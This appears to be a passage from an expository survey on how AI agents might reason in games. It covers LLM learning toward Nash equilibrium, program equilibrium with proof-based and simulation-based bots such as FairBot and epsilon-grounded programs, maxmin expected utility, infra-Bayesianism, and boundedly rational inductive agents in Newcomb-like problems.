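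The theorem adapts Kalai and Lehrer's result to agents that don't maximise expected utility exactly. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so Kang supposes that an agent samples a hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and responds to that, much as in Thompson sampling. If the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their responses become nearly optimal over time, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result also holds when each agent must learn its own payoffs from noisy experience. Agents that look only one round ahead still approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but can't be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

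Kang assumes a grain of truth instead of constructing one. The theorem, which follows work by the economist Thomas Norman, avoids Nachbar's result by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the course that play actually takes. Norman found that even this is impossible in some games, so Kang excludes them. A game is excluded if every player would get less by revealing an act and facing the opponent's best reply than by responding to whichever known odds of the opponent's would hurt that player most. In matching pennies, each player would get 0 the first way and one half the second, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two payoffs are equal, so the theorem applies.

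The main uncertainty is whether language models satisfy the premises. Kang cites evidence that they learn from examples in a roughly Bayesian way, but mostly in settings where what they are learning about stays fixed, unlike an opponent who is also learning. Kang also reports that earlier studies often found that ordinary models departed from equilibrium and reacted strongly to small changes in wording.

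In the tests, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played five repeated games against each other, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. Kang compared the unaided model with two procedures built around it. In one, the model predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. In the other, it inferred the opponent's strategy, sampled a hypothesis and compared plans for the rest of the game. Kang reports that, in line with the theory, one-step prediction was often enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but equilibria that depend on future rounds required longer planning.

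These results support the distinction between short-sighted and far-sighted reasoning better than the broader claim about independently built agents. Each player faced a copy of the same model using the same procedure, which is the case where its guesses about the opponent are most likely to include the truth. The agents that looked ahead were also following an explicit procedure for sampling and planning, so their success doesn't show that a model would reason this way unprompted. Finally, no finite series of rounds can confirm a theorem about what happens eventually, especially one that sets no limit on how long the players take to learn enough.

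## What changes when players can read each other's decision procedures?

A player who can read her opponent's decision procedure doesn't need to learn about the opponent from experience, which can go wrong if her initial beliefs rule out the truth. She also doesn't need a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Game theorists study this case by having each player submit a computer program to play for her. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an act.

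J. V. Howard described such a game in 1988, and Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) developed it into a general theory. The theory relies on von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

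Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit it, both get 3. If one of them switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

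A causal reasoner can accept this. She submits her program before the other one runs, and the other program reads it, so her choice causes what the other program does.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain many other outcomes. Players can reach a pair of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when they could produce it by randomising independently and each gets at least as much as the other could hold her to, which in this game is 1. For example, player 1's program might cooperate while player 2's tosses a fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. If each program defects whenever the other's text differs from the specified text, player 1 does best to keep her program despite the unequal payoffs, because any other would get her at most 1.

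These equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if a comment is added to CliqueBot's code, the original will defect against the edited version, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. The edited version defects too, so both players get 1. The same happens if one player writes the program in a different language. CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable program texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

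### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because logicians can encode both as numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

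Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to start the regress again. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, none answered correctly at first. Most expected both proof searches to fail, which would lead both programs to defect.

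The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is that

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This is so even though the conditional claims only that φ is true if PA proves it.

To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA can then carry out the following argument:

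1. If ψ is provable, so is "if ψ is provable, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, it is also provable that ψ is provable, because PA can check the proof.
3. From 1 and 2, if ψ is provable, φ is provable.
4. By the supposition, if φ is provable, φ is true. So if ψ is provable, φ is true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to ψ, so this argument is itself a proof of ψ.
6. ψ is therefore provable, and φ follows by line 4.

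Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation in five lines, each of which PA can prove:

1. □A → B and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
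4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Neither program has to simulate the other or move first. The argument also doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same five lines as for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

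*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) solves the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Both programs search for proofs up to the same maximum length, in a proof system that treats the two acts as interchangeable symbols. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof that one program is looking for into an equally long proof that the other is looking for. So the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 4, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

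FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 rather than 3. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It needs a stronger system than PA for the extra requirement. FairBot defects against a defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it cannot prove its own consistency.

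### When the search has to stop

As defined so far, FairBot might search forever, so no one could run it. Critch's version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies defect against each other if k is tiny, but Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that they cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

A bounded search can find the proof once the limit, k characters, is large enough, because the proof does not go through the endless chain of "it can prove that I can prove that...". It is a fixed general argument applied to a particular k, so in efficient notation it grows only with the number of digits in k. Raising k from a million to a billion adds 999 million characters to the search limit, but only three digits each time the proof mentions k. Critch extended the result to programs with different texts and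 different limits, provided that each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, to check that bounded FairBots cooperate. They proved what the programs would do rather than running them, because searching every proof up to a useful length would be far too slow. Nobody knows how large k has to be for them to cooperate, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a standard proof system as an open problem.

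A bounded program may also defect against an opponent that would certainly have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues describe such an opponent, which searches for a proof that the other program's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with FairBot_k, because no such proof exists. But to prove that it will cooperate, FairBot_k has to show that its search fails, and it is an open question whether a proof of that failure can be short enough for FairBot_k to find.

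When a search for a proof of at most k characters fails, there may be no proof of that failure within the same limit. For example, a program could search for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds nothing and defects. "This program defects" is true but has no proof of at most k characters. If the failure of a search could always be proved within that limit, this statement could be too.

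Critch thinks that FairBots are a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two of them run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so by the causal formula each would do better to print "defect". Yet no program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate. A causal reasoner can reply that a program that switched to "defect" at the last moment would be a different program, with a different text for FairBot to read. She has a causal reason to submit FairBot, but if she could still override it after the other program had finished, she would have no causal reason to let it cooperate, as in the toxin puzzle. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating both when she submits the program and when she could override it.

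### Cooperating by simulation

If a program is hard to analyse, as a large neural network is, it may be impossible to prove much about it. Running it is easier, but two programs that always simulate each other never halt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

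When two of these *ε-grounded* programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one of them takes the first step and cooperates. Every program further out copies this, so both players cooperate. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is

(1 − ε)ⁿ × ε

and the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, that is 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations, or 20 runs counting the original program. There is about a 0.6% chance of needing 100 simulations or more, and zero chance that the chain never ends.

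The program works like tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with the innermost simulation as the first round. Unlike FairBot, it can lose a little to a defector, because it cooperates with her 5% of the time. The defector averages 4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.15, much less than the 3 she would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, two ε-grounded programs form an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3.

With three players, this method may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program that simulates both opponents 95% of the time starts an average of 1.9 new simulations, each of which starts 1.9 more, so the process has about a 95% chance of running forever. They instead have each program first draw a random number of time steps. It then simulates the others with random inputs altered to put them on earlier steps, so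 the simulations must eventually stop.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if such programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold her to by acting independently. Without shared random numbers, the programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

In one example, three pirates play a game to divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does.

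Suppose all the programs cooperate, and pirate 1 replaces hers with one that defects three quarters of the time. The other programs can detect this only through simulations that use their own random numbers. Each therefore detects it at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she still averages about 10.66. Since she gains either way, full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation without shared random numbers, unless they can punish a defector by refusing to halt. Programs that compare each other's text can sustain it, because they detect any change to pirate 1's program.

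In some games, a program can do better by simulating the other program more than once. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can either keep all $6 or return $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, it passes the test with probability 3/4 and then keeps an average of $3, so player 2 expects $2.25. That is more than the $2 he would get by always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2's expected payoff falls to about $1.69, and he does best to return $4 every time.

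### Which program should a player submit?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs built on different principles can still cooperate. An ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program will. So if it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates, then it does, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

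The table shows the average payoff to a player who submits the program on the left, with ε at 0.05 and no limit on proof length. Here, PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects at least 95% of the time against an unconditional defector.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | ε-grounded | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
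| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ε-grounded | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 4 | 1 |

Any two programs from FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program form an equilibrium. Each correctly predicts what the other will do, so their mutual prediction reaches a definite answer.

The players still have to choose their programs without seeing each other's choice. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, as do two FairBots, but a CliqueBot and a FairBot get 1 each. Choosing between these two programs is therefore a coordination problem like the Stag Hunt, and a player should submit CliqueBot only if she is more than 50% confident that her opponent will. No program is a best response to every opponent, because CliqueBot and its edited version each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. It is also still an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that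 always defect.

Duclaux and colleagues searched for all the equilibria in a library of eight programs that includes FairBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional programs. Their payoffs are the ones used here with 1 subtracted from each. Adding it back, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- Both players always cooperate and get 3.
- Each player randomises over three programs, both cooperate about 61% of the time, and each expects 2.5.
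- Both players always defect and get 1.

They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and the more successful ones become more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. The outcomes of a few match-ups depend on the open question about proofs of failed searches, and assuming the opposite answer lowered the figure for the original eight programs from 100% to 95.9%.

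This gives some reason to expect cooperation where programs meet many opponents and people copy the successful ones. Two strangers who each submit a program once have no such history to rely on. Each can read the other's program only after her own is final, so she still needs credences about which program the other will submit.

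## Can an agent decide well without a probability for every state?

A player who submits a program to play against a stranger's program might be able to say only that the chance of meeting FairBot is between 30% and 70%. Expected utility theory requires her to pick a single probability, but some theorists think she can decide well without one.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent who has a set Q of probability distributions over the states. She values an act f at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it:

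V(f) = min over q in Q of Σ q(s) × u(f(s))

She then picks the act with the highest V. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. If Q has a single member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If Q contains every distribution, she looks only at each act's worst outcome.

### Why a cautious player tosses a coin

Suppose player 1 in matching pennies, who wants the coins to match, thinks player 2 will show heads with a probability q between 0.3 and 0.7. Showing heads has an expected payoff of 2q − 1 for her, and showing tails has an expected payoff of 1 − 2q.

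| | If q = 0.3 | If q = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show heads | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Show tails | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She strictly prefers to toss the coin, because it protects her whichever side player 2 favours, whereas an expected utility maximiser is at best indifferent between tossing it and choosing a side herself. The cautious player's preference violates the independence axiom, because she ranks a mixture of two equally good acts above either one. She has this preference only if Q contains probabilities both above and below one half. If she thinks q is between 0.6 and 0.8, heads is worth at least 0.2 and she shows heads.

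However, if the coin lands heads and she applies the rule again, showing heads has a worst case of −0.4, while tossing again is worth 0. She therefore tosses again, and never shows a coin.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player knows the other's odds, so even cautious players have nothing to be cautious about. Earlier theories therefore allowed players' beliefs about each other to be somewhat wrong. *Ambiguous Act Equilibria* (Bade 2007) instead lets players base their choices on events to which others can't assign odds. For example, a professor might set an exam on topic A if her basil plant has more than 300 leaves. Students can know this rule without knowing the chance of topic A. Bade proves that in two-player games, under mild conditions on preferences, the acts that can occur in such equilibria are exactly those that can occur in ordinary mixed equilibria, so someone who saw only the acts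 could not tell whether the players were cautious. With three or more players, the results can differ.

### Deriving the value of a game

Von Neumann advised players in zero-sum games to maximize their worst expected payoff, but his and Morgenstern's expected utility axioms do not imply this advice. In *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994) tried to derive it from axioms about how a player ranks whole games. Each game is a table of outcomes in which she controls the row and someone else controls the column.

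Most of their axioms are familiar. She can rank all the tables consistently, small changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and a table that is at least as good in every cell is at least as good overall. She also isn't indifferent between everything. In place of full independence, they require only that mixing two tables with the same sure prize, or the same lottery in every cell, does not change how they compare. The new axiom has two halves:

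- If we replace two columns with two copies of their weighted average, she is no worse off.
- If we replace two rows with two copies of their weighted average, she is no better off.

Averaging columns takes away the other player's power to choose between them, and averaging rows takes away hers. Hart and colleagues prove that a player satisfies all the axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that she ranks tables by

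V = max over p of min over q of Σ p(a) × q(b) × u(a, b)

where p is a mixture of her rows, q is a mixture of the columns, and the sum runs over all the cells. This is von Neumann's value of the game.

Moriarty's table shows how the axiom works. If he goes to Dover, he gets 100 if Holmes is there and 0 if Holmes is at Canterbury. If he stops at Canterbury, he gets −50 if Holmes is at Dover and 100 if Holmes is at Canterbury. Averaging the columns with weights 2/5 and 3/5 turns every cell into 40, so a sure 40 is at least as good for him as the game. Averaging the rows with weights 3/5 and 2/5 also turns every cell into 40, so a sure 40 is no better than the game. The game is therefore worth 40 to him.

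The first half of the axiom assumes that the other player is an enemy. In the Stag Hunt, where player 1 gets 3 or 0 from A and 2 or 1 from B, averaging the columns equally gives her 1.5 in every cell. Under the axiom, she should like this at least as much as the original game. But if she trusts her partner to choose A, she expects 3 from the original game and prefers it. Hart and colleagues also concede that they have derived only how a player should value a zero-sum game. They have not shown that a rational player must use the mixture that guarantees this value.

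### Learning with sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism*, set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), extends worst-case choice to agents who learn. It is meant for agents whose beliefs lack a grain of truth because the world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. Each of a Bayesian's hypotheses has to assign probabilities to every bit, so the hypotheses may all be false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make those zeros certain, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits. An agent with this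 hypothesis can learn the pattern in the even bits and use it without predicting the odd ones.

She has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, but evaluates each hypothesis by its worst member. A policy π is worth

V(π) = Σ prior(h) × [min over μ in h of the expected utility of π under μ]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h.

Kosoy and Appel also had to deal with the player who keeps tossing her coin. Their update rule keeps a record, for each distribution, of the expected utility from possibilities that did not occur. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and player 1 had planned to show tails if it landed tails. For each q, that unrealised half of the plan was worth ½ × (1 − 2q). She adds this to the value of what she might do now:

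show heads: ½ × (2q − 1) + ½ × (1 − 2q) = 0

toss again: ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 2q), which is −0.2 at worst

So she shows heads, as she had planned. Like an updateless reasoner, she acts on a plan she made before she saw the evidence, but she can follow it one step at a time.

Kosoy told Filan that good results in zero-sum games require little extra work, because the agent already imagines it is playing against an adversary. Questions about other games were still largely open in 2021. Kosoy expected to prove that infra-Bayesian players would eventually use only strategies that are best responses to some belief about rational opponents. She saw this as a possible alternative to a shared reflective oracle.

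### Putting a predictor into the worst case

Worst-case choice on its own recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box may yield nothing, while taking both yields at least $1,000. Kosoy and Appel get a different answer by changing the agent's model of the predictor. In their model, the predictor has written down a prediction, and the agent has no idea what it is. If she acts against it, she receives infinite utility.

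| Policy | The prediction was "one box" | The prediction was "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction would bring the agent infinite reward, so it is never the worst case. She therefore compares policies as if the predictor were always right, and takes one box. Kosoy defends the infinite reward by arguing that no experience could count against it, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, replaces the reward with a contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction, that course of events is impossible in the model and adds nothing to her expected loss.

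The same post applies the model to a blackmail case on which the evidential formula does badly. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner perfectly, sends her a letter if and only if one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays, because paying is good evidence that she has no termites. The expected losses of the two policies are

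pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The infra-Bayesian refuses, as a causal reasoner would.

The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second if and only if he expects the agent to take it alone when she sees it full. Even if she plans to do that, he may predict otherwise and leave the box empty, and then she can't prove him wrong. Her worst case therefore includes the empty box, and her good policy earns her nothing extra. The method works if the prediction is instead about what she would do on seeing the box empty. If she plans to take only the second box when it is empty, a predictor who left it empty because he expected her to take both would be wrong, and the model rules this out.

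A two-boxer will not be persuaded, because her argument is about the case in which the million is there and she takes both boxes, and that case is impossible by assumption in the model. The model shows how an agent could consistently learn to take one box, but it doesn't show why she should.

### A first test

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

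Their main experiment used two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agents did not know which arm was which, or whether the world was safe or risky. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both worlds possible without assigning them probabilities, while each Bayesian agent had a prior probability that the world was risky. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, meaning they always chose the arm with the higher expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knew which world it was in.

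| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

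When danger was common, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its median regret was about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's when danger was rare. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world.

Comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian who has the wrong prior overstates the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage. The regret figures imply that choosing the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian who knows which arm yields a reward more often should therefore avoid that arm once her credence in a risky world passes 4%. The study tested only priors of 1% and 99%. A Bayesian who started at 10% would probably have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent.

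In another experiment, an unknown mechanism could reset the arms' reward probabilities every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme case, but noted that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

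They also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent switched to taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy passed 55%, which is also where the evidential formula switches. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

All these problems are single choices with few possible outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues list larger hypothesis classes and multi-step decisions as future work. A more basic limitation is that the agent's hypotheses included the true world in both the trap and Newcomb experiments. The theory is meant for acting well in a world too complex for any hypothesis to describe completely, and these experiments do not test that.

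### Hypotheses that make promises

A different proposal drops probabilities over states. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with an offer that defeats a perfect reasoner. She can take ½ for certain, or an option that pays 1 if her decision procedure would take the ½ and 0 otherwise. Whichever option she concludes she will choose, the other is worth more.

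Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an act, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the acts it did not choose. The agent also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are procedures that recommend an act in each round and promise a reward for it. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

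- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. Over those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

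So the agent may ignore a hypothesis that predicts little reward, but it must repeatedly test one that predicts a lot, and may reject it only if the actual reward falls short of the prediction.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each round the agent does the following:

1. It takes a bid from each hypothesis, equal to the promised reward or the balance of the account, whichever is smaller.
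2. It follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, and uses that bid as its own estimate.
3. It subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward.
4. It pays every account a small allowance. The allowances shrink over time, but each account's total still grows without limit.

A hypothesis runs out of money if it promises rewards that don't arrive, but its allowance eventually pays for another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, promise a reward of 1 for a different action, and never be tested.

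### One agent in a repeated Newcomb problem

Suppose the transparent box always holds 0.1, the opaque one holds 0.9 or nothing, and the predictor is always right. The agent considers three hypotheses:

- "Take one box" promises 0.9.
- "Take both, modestly" promises 0.1.
- "Take both, confidently" promises 1. It reasons like a two-boxer who expects to find the opaque box full.

Suppose each account starts empty and receives 1/n in round n, and "take one box" wins the tie in round 1. In round 2 the confident hypothesis bids 1 and wins. The agent takes both boxes and gets 0.1, so the account drops from 1 to 0.1 before the new allowance. "Take one box" wins round 3 with a bid of 0.9 and breaks even. After that, the confident hypothesis wins only when its allowances have raised its account above 0.9, in rounds 4, 9, 20, 44, 98, 218 and 485. Over the first 1,000 rounds the agent takes both boxes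 eight times and averages about 0.894. The modest hypothesis would deliver the reward it promises, but it never wins because that reward is too low.

This follows from a general theorem. If the agent can quickly identify an option in each round that pays at least L when chosen, its long-run average reward is at least L. Here L is 0.9. By the same theorem, the agent also takes the sure ½ in the offer where the perfect reasoner failed.

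A causal reasoner will object that the tests are misleading. Whenever the agent took one box, it could also have taken the other 0.1, but the tests never show this because the predictor empties the opaque box whenever a test takes place. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents generally agree with the evidential formula, and argue that it can be perverse to judge an agent by the rewards of acts it didn't take.

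They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes act 1 with probability p. Act 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and act 2 always pays p/4 more. The agent's regret for not always taking act 2 is p²/4, which is smallest when p is 0. But the agent's expected reward is then ¼, whereas always taking act 1 earns ¾.

### When two such agents meet

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a *folk theorem*, the usual name for a result that a great many outcomes of a game are possible. If a probability distribution over the pairs of acts in a two-player game gives each player more than she could guarantee herself with an unmixed act, then there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose long-run frequencies of play come as close to that distribution as one likes. Conversely, every boundedly rational inductive agent that considers a few very simple hypotheses averages at least what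 it could guarantee with an unmixed act.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, the agents can therefore learn to cooperate nearly always. They don't do so from fear of later punishment, because each agent cares only about the current round. In the proof, the agents share a random device that determines when they run tests. Whenever one tests defection, the other defects too, so a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for defecting always turns out to be wrong. This shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely. If two agents scheduled their tests separately, each might often test defection while the other cooperated, and receive the high reward that the hypothesis predicted.

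The guarantee is also weak in games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, a player who doesn't randomise could lose every round, while choosing by a fair coin guarantees an average of 0. The theory doesn't require agents to randomise, because Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on having a coin that nobody can predict.

### Too much caution, or too many experiments

Worst-case choice can make cooperation harder even when neither player is hostile. In the Stag Hunt, a cautious player chooses A only if her whole range of probabilities for the other player choosing A is above one half. If both players' ranges run from 0.4 to 0.9, they both choose B and get 1 each instead of 3. A narrower range could lead them both to choose A, but they would need to justify that range, much as a Bayesian needs to justify her prior.

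Boundedly rational inductive agents have the opposite fault of experimenting too readily. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for an act that occasionally causes a disaster, the agent has to keep trying that act forever, though less and less often. The theory sets no limit on how long the agent takes to learn. It also gives no guidance for a choice that comes only once, such as that of the man in Damascus, who could not test "flee to Aleppo" and then correct his mistake.

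An agent that considers only the current round can also earn much less than it could have. Suppose the predictor in the repeated Newcomb problem expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking both boxes then always yields 0.1 more than taking one in the same round, and a hypothesis can recommend it on that basis without ever overestimating the reward. The agent ends up taking both boxes almost every time and averaging about 0.1 a round, although it could have earned 0.9 a round by always taking one.
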